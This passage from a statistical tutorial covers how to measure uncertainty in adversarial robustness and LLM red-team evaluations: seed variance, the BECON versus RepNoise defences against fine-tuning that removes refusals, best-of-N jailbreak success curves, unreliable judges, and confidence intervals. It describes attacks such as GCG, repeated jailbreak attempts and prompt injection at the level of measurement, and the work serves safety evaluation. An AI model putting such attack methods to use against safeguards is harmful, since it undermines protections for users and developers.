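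A failed proof also doesn't mean that the network can be fooled. Ordinary MNIST classifiers usually withstand attacks this small on nearly every image, so the verifier probably ran out of time on many of the images it failed to certify. Le and Cao do not separate these timeouts from inputs where the verifier found an adversarial example. Their 28.9 points therefore measure how much provable robustness depends on the seed, and robust accuracy under an attack could vary much less.

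#### The survey of 11 papers

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers from 2019 to 2026 that report improvements in certified robustness. None gave a confidence interval. The papers' largest improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the largest standard deviation across seeds on either dataset.

With only ten seeds per dataset, the standard deviations are uncertain, so Le and Cao tested whether the true standard deviations exceed the two largest improvements, 9.85 and 8.5 points. The evidence that they do is overwhelming for MNIST. For Mars, the p-value is 0.171 for 9.85 points and 0.0456 for 8.5 points. The second is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Le and Cao tested the largest of six standard deviations, one for each budget, and did not correct for that choice. At the other five budgets, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points.

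They used few seeds because verification takes a lot of computation. The nine combinations of dataset and budget they report already required 9,000 attempted proofs.

The survey shows that the field has neglected seed variance, but not how large that variance was in the 11 papers. Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary loss, whereas much of the surveyed work designs or trains networks to be easier to certify, which could make the results vary less between seeds. Measuring the variance would require retraining each published method several times.

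### Lucky seeds and small test sets

A network can score well because it is more robust or because the test set happens to suit it. To distinguish the two, Le and Cao split the 100 inputs into halves of 50 and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The method comes from Jordan (2023), who applied it to ordinary accuracy in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*.

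The correlation between the halves was at least 96.6% on MNIST but fell as low as 31.1% on Mars. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed's advantage carries over to new inputs on some datasets but not reliably on others. However, halves of 50 inputs are very noisy, and noise alone lowers a correlation.

Suppose the score on all 100 inputs has variance $T$ between seeds, of which $v$ is luck with the particular inputs. Each half has twice as much luck, $2v$, while the real differences $T-v$ stay the same. The expected correlation is then

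$$\rho=\frac{T-v}{(T-v)+2v}=\frac{T-v}{T+v}.$$

If the networks succeed or fail on each input independently, $v$ is at most $p(1-p)/100$. The last column of the table uses that maximum.

| Dataset and budget | Mean certified | Seed standard deviation (points) | Most that luck would give (points) | Measured correlation | Correlation expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 3.9 | 98.9% | 94% |
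| MNIST 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 98.6% | 94% |
| MNIST 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 | 96.6% | 92% |
| Mars 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 83.4% | 34% |
| Mars 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 41.6% | 5% |
| Mars 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 31.1% | 19% |
| Mars 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 45.5% | 23% |
| Mars 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 57.6% | 18% |
| Mars 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 | 73.3% | 71% |

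Every measured correlation is higher than the one expected from noise, so sampling noise is more than enough to explain the low values on Mars. The measured values are probably higher because some inputs are easy for all ten networks and others are hard for all of them, so chance affects the results less. The real difference between the datasets is the size of the seed effect, which is large enough on MNIST to detect despite the noise of 50 inputs.

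The 31.1% correlation is also imprecise: with ten networks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −40% to 79%. If we take the estimate at face value, a little under half the variance in the 100-input score comes from real differences between networks, which have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Testing the same networks on 1,000 inputs would then raise the expected correlation between halves to about 82%. This would make it easier to see which networks are more robust, but it would not reduce the 4-point standard deviation between them.

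Le and Cao also object to training several networks and keeping the most robust one. They call this tuning the seed on the test set, and warn that the chosen network may not remain the most robust. The objection is sound if the developer chooses the network and reports its score on the same inputs. Using separate sets for choosing and reporting avoids the problem, and on MNIST the high correlations suggest that the chosen network would keep its advantage.

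#### When seeds only look different

Jordan found that the seed had almost no real effect on ordinary accuracy. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths. After the longest training, test accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points between runs, and some pairs of runs differed by more than a point. But the networks that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

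Jordan also derived a way to estimate the real seed variance without splitting the test set. Let $V$ be the variance of the whole-set score across seeds and $q_i$ the share of networks that classify example $i$ correctly. Then

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(V-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i(1-q_i)\right).$$

The subtracted sum is what the variance would be if each network's errors on different examples were independent. With few seeds, it should be multiplied by $J/(J-1)$, because the $q_i$ are estimates. The real standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 0.033 points.

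Two exceptions suggest caution about attacked images. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large was unstable, with a real standard deviation across seeds of 2.08 points. For ImageNet classifiers, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual validation images but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, whose pictures differ sharply from the training photographs. Adversarial examples also differ from ordinary training images, so robust accuracy may vary between runs even when clean accuracy is stable.

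### A ranking that changed with the seed

Variation between random seeds can reverse a comparison between defences. When a developer publishes a language model's weights, an attacker can train the model further on harmful questions and answers until it stops refusing. Some defences alter the weights before release to make this training less effective. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) proposed one such defence, BECON, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and compared it with an earlier one, RepNoise, on Llama-2-7B. A moderation model checks the replies to 699 malicious questions, and the harmful score is the percentage of replies it flags as harmful, so a lower score is better.

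To save computing, the main comparison used one seed. RepNoise did much better at two attack settings, one with 20 passes through the harmful data and one with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. Nguyen and colleagues repeated both with two more seeds:

| Attack setting | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
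| 20 passes | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

At both settings, RepNoise beat BECON with the first seed and lost to it with the other two. An interval based on the 699 questions would not have shown this dependence on the seed. With 20 passes, the first seed favoured RepNoise by 11.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points if the two sets of replies are independent. An evaluator who used only that seed would have reported a clear win for RepNoise, but the second seed favoured BECON by 19.7 points.

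Three seeds are too few to say which defence is better on average. The mean gap with 20 passes is 6.8 points in BECON's favour, but a 95% interval based on the three gaps runs from about −34 to 48 points. The defences differ much more strikingly in stability, with RepNoise's standard deviation about 9 times BECON's at one setting and 25 times at the other.

The choice of which settings to rerun also favours BECON. Nguyen and colleagues reran only settings where RepNoise had done unusually well, and results selected for being unusual tend to be less extreme when repeated. RepNoise also led at two settings they did not rerun, by 6.9 points with 50 passes and by 2.4 points with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$. The settings where BECON won were run with only one seed, and the large variation in RepNoise's results makes those wins uncertain too. The moderation model and the random sampling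 of replies add further uncertainty.

### Cases where seeds matter little

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, found that an attack on image classifiers gave very stable results across random seeds. The attack alters a picture with an image generator and queries the classifier's output probabilities to choose the changes. They ran it with three seeds against eleven classifiers on 1,000 images, in four configurations. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.2 points for any one classifier's accuracy and at most 0.3 points for the average accuracy of all eleven.

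This is about what we would expect if chance affected each image independently. The 1.2 points come from a classifier that averaged 13.4% accuracy under attack, for which the standard error on 1,000 images is 1.1 points. Splitting one run into batches would therefore capture most of this randomness. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of training seeds, because the eleven classifiers stayed fixed and only the attack's random choices changed.

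*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained ordinary and robust MNIST networks with five seeds each and measured how far images had to move to become adversarial. The distance for any one image varied less across seeds than distances varied across images for one seed. This supports the study's conclusions about the shape of the boundaries, but differences between seeds could still cause most of the error in an average distance. Suppose the distances have a standard deviation of 1 across images, and changing the seed shifts them all together with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over 2,500 images reduces the standard deviation due to images to 0.02 but leaves the standard deviation due to the seed at 0.2.

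A similar confusion arises when evaluators compare the standard deviation across seeds with the width of an interval. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation choices affect model rankings, calls seed variation negligible in several comparisons where the interval's half-width was 1.2 to 1.8 times the seed standard deviation. If those are 95% intervals, the half-width is about two standard errors, so the seed standard deviation was somewhat larger than the standard error. In another comparison, the seed standard deviation was 5.1 times the half-width, and the interval no longer excluded zero once it accounted for variation across five seeds.

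The seed effect can also look small by chance when there are only a few seeds. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that AI agents keep for themselves, attributed 2% of the variance in its results to seeds when it used three seeds and 69% when it used nine. The evidence for a small seed effect is stronger for the image attack, even with three seeds, because the standard deviations were small for all 44 combinations of classifier and configuration.

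### Crossing seeds with examples

An evaluator can measure both kinds of variance by testing every trained network on the same examples, which statisticians call a crossed design. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used this design to compare two small agents, one with a memory and one without, that search for a ball in a grid world. The study trained each agent with 30 seeds and tested every trained agent on the same 64 maps, three times per map with new random choices.

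For an attack evaluation, images take the place of maps. Let $y_{jit}$ be 1 if the network with seed $j$ withstands the attack on image $i$ in attempt $t$, and 0 otherwise. The model is

$$y_{jit}=\mu+a_j+b_i+c_{ji}+e_{jit}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ the effect of the seed and $b_i$ the effect of the image. The interaction $c_{ji}$ allows an image to be harder for one network than for another, and $e_{jit}$ covers differences between repeated attacks on the same network and image. With $J$ seeds, $n$ images and $r$ attempts, the variance of the average score is

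$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{nJ}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nJr}.$$

This refines the two-term formula, in which $s^2$ combined the last three sources. Adding seeds shrinks every term except $\sigma_b^2/n$. If the claim concerns only the fixed test set, that term drops out.

Reveron-Fonseca's estimates for the agent without memory, which succeeded on 59% of the maps, were 0.0032 for seeds, 0.0911 for maps, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for repeated attempts. The seed variance looks tiny beside the others, but its square root is 5.7 percentage points, and adding maps does not reduce it. These estimates imply the following standard errors for success on new maps, with one attempt per map:

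| Seeds | Maps | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 64 | 4.4 |
| 30 | 64 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 |

With 64 maps, going from 10 seeds to 30 hardly helps, because the maps are now the main limit. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that, on the fixed maps, detecting a true gap of 10 points between the two agents takes 11 seeds and detecting a gap of 5 points takes 43. Repeating each test three times only reduces the 43 seeds to 36.

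Extra test repeats helped much more when the result was a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. About 76% of the variance in that verdict came from randomness in testing, and retesting the saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 that had a memory. An attack evaluation that reports only whether a defence passed a threshold could have the same weakness.

#### Reporting both components

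An evaluator who attacks each image once per network can get the standard error from a table with one row per seed and one column per image. Let $v_{\text{rows}}$ be the variance of the $J$ row averages, which are the whole-set scores, and $v_{\text{columns}}$ the variance of the $n$ column averages. Let $w$ be the variance left after subtracting the row and column effects:

$$w=\frac{1}{(J-1)(n-1)}\sum_{j,i}\big(y_{ji}-\bar y_{j\cdot}-\bar y_{\cdot i}+\bar y\big)^2.$$

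The estimated variance of the overall average is

$$\hat V=\frac{v_{\text{rows}}}{J}+\frac{v_{\text{columns}}}{n}-\frac{w}{nJ}.$$

The leftover variance contributes to both the row and the column averages, so without the subtraction it would count twice. For a fixed test set, $v_{\text{rows}}/J$ is enough.

In an invented example, five networks score 46, 49, 50, 52 and 53% on the same 2,100 images. Their average is 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the column averages have a variance of 0.15, $w$ is about 0.124, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The standard error for a single network, ignoring the seeds, would have been 1.1 points. Subtracting $w/n$ from the variance of the five scores leaves a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, which reflects real differences between networks.

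With five seeds, the standard error must be multiplied by between 2 and 2.8 to get a 95% interval, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the seed variance. The caption should also list the individual scores, which take little space and let readers see an outlier like RepNoise's first seed. For example: "Robust accuracy 50% on 2,100 images, averaged over 5 training seeds (46, 49, 50, 52 and 53%). Standard error 1.4 points for new seeds and new images, 1.2 for new seeds on these images." An evaluator who has only one network can write: "One training seed; the interval does not cover retraining."

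## Attacks on language models: few prompts and uncertain judges

When an evaluator attacks one released language model, the training seed is fixed and adds no uncertainty, but other sources do. A typical set of harmful requests has only 100 to 500 prompts, compared with 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The model's sampled replies and the judge's verdicts add further uncertainty. Many attacks also try each prompt repeatedly and count a success if any attempt works.

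### Three batches of fifty prompts

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% exact binomial interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some papers use as few as 40 prompts, and 20 successes out of 40 would give an interval from about 34% to 66%. One reason the sets stay small is the computation that attacks require. With its default settings, the gradient-based attack GCG runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt. Beyer and colleagues concede that a small set can still reveal a large effect.

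Batch quartiles are nearly useless with so few prompts. Suppose an evaluator splits 150 prompts into three batches of 50 and gets success rates of 44%, 50% and 56%. NumPy's default rule puts the outer quartiles halfway between neighbouring results, at 47% and 53%, so with three batches the interquartile range is always half the distance from the lowest result to the highest. If the true success rate is 50%, the interquartile range for batches of 50 is about 9.5 points, but the estimate from three batches averages only about 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Fifteen batches of 10 would give enough results for quartiles, but each success rate could only be a multiple of 10%.

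Small prompt sets are a particular problem when successful attacks are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts. If the model gives a harmful reply to 1% of such prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful replies in the benchmark is 0.5%. If the rate is 0.1%, that chance is 59%. Seeing none is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1% but weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

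Implementation choices can matter as much as the number of prompts. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B in several ways that a careful researcher might choose, varying the conversation template, the filter on permitted characters and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) lowered it to 47%. Like other fixed settings, these choices shift all the batches together.

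### Repeated attempts on one prompt

An attack can have the same 50% success rate against two very different models. It might always work on half the prompts and never on the rest for one model, but work half the time on every prompt for the other. If an evaluator draws prompts at random and tries each one once, the results for the two models have the same distribution, and so do their batch quartiles.

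Repeating the attempts distinguishes the two cases. In NIST's terms, all the variance is between prompts in the first case and within prompts in the second. A second run on the same 150 prompts would give the first model the same score, while the second model's score would vary with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The difference between the models is much larger if one success in several attempts is enough to count a prompt as broken. The last column shows an intermediate case, in which many prompts are very easy or very hard for the attacker.

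| Attempts per prompt | Always works on half the prompts | Works half the time on every prompt | Intermediate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 96.9% | 75.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% | 94.4% |

Published results show this kind of variation between test cases. The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so some test cases must have been much harder than others.

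The average success rate can also stay the same while the variation between prompts changes. In one experiment in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings and drew 49 replies per prompt from each setting. The single-reply success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are), but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature throughout. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 replies.

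The prompt is the sampling unit for an interval meant to generalize to new prompts, however many attempts the evaluator makes at each one. Ten attempts at each of 150 prompts do not give 1,500 independent results.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the variation between prompts with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. Each prompt has its own success probability $\theta$ per attempt, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The prompt survives $N$ independent attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging over the distribution gives the expected share of prompts that survive:

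$$1-S(N)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $S(N)$ is the success rate after $N$ attempts and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The intermediate case in the table has $\alpha=\beta=0.5$.

For large $N$, only $\alpha$ controls how fast the surviving share shrinks. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have success probabilities close to zero, so progress is slow. With $\alpha=0.3$, ten times as many attempts halve the surviving share. (One sentence in the paper has the effect of $\alpha$ the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

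To use the model, the evaluator makes $n$ attempts on each prompt, counts the successes and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version then starts from the measured success rate at $n$ attempts:

$$\hat S(N)=1-\big(1-S(n)\big)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

If an attack succeeds on 80% of prompts within 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula predicts 90% within 1,000.

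Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.66 points on average. A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed success rate as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on a single attempt but more successful when each was allowed 15.

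The prediction still depends on which prompts are in the set. Cutting the number of prompts from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. The proposed confidence interval covers uncertainty in $\hat\alpha$ but treats $S(n)$ as exact. If $S(n)$ is 80% on 159 prompts, its standard error as an estimate for new prompts is 3.2 points, which adds about 1.6 points to the uncertainty of the prediction.

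The basic model also implies that every prompt eventually breaks, but some may never do so, for instance because a filter blocks the request before the model answers. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of prompts is unbreakable, so the attack success rate levels off at $1-\pi$. A hundred attempts may be too few to distinguish an unbreakable prompt from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts.

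### Prompts that resemble each other

Benchmarks often include families of prompts that share a template or paraphrase the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so these prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. To get an effective sample size, Kaur divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per family. This is the same correction used earlier for several scans from one patient.

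For 150 prompts and a success rate of 50%, a correlation of only 0.1 has these effects:

| Prompts per family | Families | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 15 | 79 | 5.6 |
| 25 | 6 | 44 | 7.5 |

As with patients, the evaluator should keep each family in a single batch. With ten prompts per family, batches of 50 made from five complete families have a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with about 7.1 for unrelated prompts. But there are only three such batches, so it would be better to treat each of the 15 families as a group and apply the random group formula to their averages.

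Messages from human attackers are even more strongly clustered, because an expert may send a hundred of them and choose each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, and an independent repetition requires a fresh start with a different operator or seed.

### Judges that disagree

Everything so far assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested that assumption with Garak, a popular open-source program that runs many kinds of attack and reports a success rate for each. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models across 25 attack categories. They then compared the labels from Garak's built-in judges, which mostly look for fixed words or patterns, with a language model's labels for the same replies. The labels differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on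 more than half in six.

To estimate which judge was right, Erez and colleagues used another language model as a third judge, which agreed with a human on 93% of the 200 verdicts they checked. Measured against the third judge, the built-in judges were 72% accurate in the 22 disputed categories and the first language model was 89% accurate, although the built-in judges did better in four of those categories. Erez and colleagues estimate that the uncertainty due to the judge is up to 33 percentage points either way for some success rates.

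*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 replies. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small chat models given a short set of instructions. Precision is the share of replies the judge labelled harmful that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge identified. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures for precision, recall and accuracy.

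| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of replies labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same replies could therefore yield a success rate of 3% or 53%. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, which may explain some of the low recall. Larger models might also do better.

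Attacks can make judging harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under several attacks and found that judges performed close to chance. The labels cover only replies that an initial judge had flagged as harmful. This concentrates the test on difficult cases, so the result cannot be generalized to all replies, most of which are plain refusals. It does show that many reported attack successes are false. Best-of-N attacks, which keep trying variations of a prompt, benefited especially from judges' mistakes.

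If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and the errors are independent, a prompt that never elicits anything harmful still has a 63% chance of counting as a success within 100 attempts. The beta model doesn't correct for this. Its success probabilities include the judge's errors, so even an accurate forecast for 1,000 attempts predicts the judge's verdicts rather than actual harm.

### Why the batches do not reveal a biased judge

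Let $a$ be the true success rate for single attempts, $t$ the probability that the judge flags a harmful reply, and $f$ the probability that it flags a harmless one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$ta+f(1-a).$$

If $a$ is 50%, $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 30%, the measured rate is 60% on average. Every random batch has the same expected shift of 10 points, so the whole band moves up, but its width hardly changes. For batches of 50, the standard deviation falls from 7.1 points to 6.9. With 90 apparent successes on 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 68%, which excludes the true rate of 50%. Adding prompts would narrow the interval around 60% without correcting the shift.

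An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes this classic correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in this notation is

$$\hat a=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{t-f}.$$

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes, $t$ and $f$ have to come from a separate sample with known labels. In the example, the correction gives $(60-30)/(90-30)$, or 50%. Dividing by 0.6 also raises the standard error from 4.0 to 6.7 points, not counting error in $t$ and $f$.

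Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. This removes false successes but does not restore the real ones the judge missed. Here the precision is 75%, so the corrected rate would be 45%, which is too low.

Neither correction is safe if the evaluator measured the judge's errors on different material. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these error rates can depend on what the judge reads, so an evaluator generally cannot reuse one agent's rates for another. Suppose a second model also has a true success rate of 50%, but because of its style of reply, the judge has a $t$ of 76% and an $f$ of 16%. The measured rate is 46%, and correcting it with the first model's error rates would give 27%.

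A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) collected ten verdicts instead of one and counted an attack as successful only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. They did not fall when the judge's temperature was set to zero, which suggests that the judge's random sampling caused the drop.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates, but requiring all ten verdicts to flag a reply as harmful is very strict. A judge that correctly flags a harmful reply 90% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Taking the majority of the ten verdicts would reduce the noise without missing so many harmful replies. They also tested only ten prompts, so a changed result on one prompt moves the success rate by 10 points.

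### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The second, measurement validity, requires that the prompts and the judge capture what the evaluator claims to measure.

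Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of prompts and GCG on 31%. The first attack could pick the most promising of 392 replies per prompt, while GCG had only one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 replies. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B with no attack and sampled 50 replies to each. At a high temperature, 83% of the prompts had at least one reply that the judge classified as a success. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, and the 83% may be too high because one false positive among 50 replies is enough to count a prompt as a success. The result is still a reason to require that any attack with many attempts beat repeated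 sampling without an attack.

Counting many attempts is legitimate, and Feng and colleagues argue that it is more realistic because real attackers can automate thousands of tries. But comparing the two attacks is misleading when they get different numbers of attempts.

The choice of prompts can make an attack success rate invalid, as can the judging. The earlier study reported that attacks succeeded on over 80% of prompts about political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts and found that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

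A judge can violate the second condition even if it is equally accurate on both models. In the example with measured rates of 60% and 46%, the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target model and each attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for any new attack or defence. That would expose a large bias, but an error rate estimated from 100 replies is uncertain by several percentage points.

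### What developers report

Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with exact numbers of harmful results and trials. None of the disclosures described how strongly the results were correlated. Without these figures, a reader cannot calculate a reliable interval, even if the developer ran the tests well.

Anthropic's Claude 2 model card reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, before accounting for sampling error.

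The more recent Claude Opus 4.6 card breaks success rates down by number of attempts, the setting the model works in and whether safeguards are on, which addresses part of the comparison problem. The figures VentureBeat quotes from it are single percentages without intervals. In the summary of its Claude Mythos 5 card, Anthropic calls the model's result on an outside prompt-injection benchmark the lowest yet, also without giving an interval.

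Some academic papers now report uncertainty better. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests attacks on models that accept images and gives 95% intervals for the success rates of the leading methods. On 100 cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, one version of its attack succeeded 64% of the time (54.2% to 72.7%), while the strongest earlier attack succeeded 20% of the time (13.3% to 28.9%). Against Gemini-3.5-Flash, the two best attacks succeeded 85% and 84% of the time, and the paper advises caution about that one-point lead.

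## Other intervals, and how to compare two attacks or defences

The interval of 54.2% to 72.7% for 64 successes in 100 matches a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The more familiar method, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 54.6% to 73.4%. The two intervals hardly differ here, but the methods diverge as the success rate approaches zero, which is the result developers aim for.

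### Five intervals for twelve successes

Suppose an attack succeeds on 12 of 100 unrelated prompts, with one attempt per prompt and a reliable judge. The evaluator wants a 95% interval for the attack's success rate on similar prompts.

The familiar normal interval uses a standard error estimated from the observed rate $\hat p$. It assumes that the observed rate would follow a bell curve if the evaluator repeated the sampling. If no attempt succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point.

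Wilson's interval takes the standard error from each candidate rate instead. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. With $x$ successes in $n$ attempts and $z=1.96$, this gives

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\ \pm\ \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

Because $z^2$ is nearly 4, the centre is roughly the rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data.

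The Clopper-Pearson exact interval uses binomial probabilities rather than a normal approximation. It includes a candidate rate if, at that rate, the chance of a result at least as high as the observed one and the chance of a result at least as low are both 2.5% or more. If attempts are independent, its coverage (the share of such intervals that contain the true value) is at least 95%, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

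A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a distribution of beliefs about the rate before the data are seen. If the prior is uniform, so that all rates are equally plausible, the distribution after $x$ successes in $n$ trials is a beta distribution with parameters $1+x$ and $1+n-x$. The interval runs from its 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. A different prior would change the interval, most noticeably in small samples.

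The bootstrap draws 100 results with replacement from the 100 observed ones, computes the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the simulated rates are the ends of the interval. The method assumes the sample represents the population well.

The last column of the table gives the coverage of each method for samples of 100 when the true success rate is 1%:

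| Method | 12 successes in 100 | 0 successes in 100 | Coverage at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.6% to 18.4% | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 7.0% to 19.8% | 0% to 3.7% | 92% |
| Exact | 6.4% to 20.0% | 0% to 3.6% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 7.0% to 19.8% | 0.03% to 3.6% | 92% |
| Bootstrap over prompts | 6% to 19% | 0% to 0% | 63% |

With 12 successes, any of these intervals is adequate. With no successes, the normal and bootstrap intervals both imply that the attack can never work. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of samples contain no successes, and both intervals then miss the true rate. The Bayesian interval has a smaller problem with no successes, which is that it excludes a rate of exactly zero. An evaluator who only needs an upper limit can avoid this by using a one-sided interval.

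*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. With no successes in 100, the interval then runs from 0% to 2.9%. The repair is most useful for metrics that have no interval formula of their own, such as the F1 score, which combines a judge's precision and recall.

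The bootstrap does not work for every complicated metric, though. A resample of 2,100 images contains only about 1,330 different ones, because some images appear more than once. The geometric metric called coverage depends on the number of different images, so for the 2,100 held-out MNIST images the bootstrap results would centre near 9% instead of the expected 14%.

### The argument over the normal approximation

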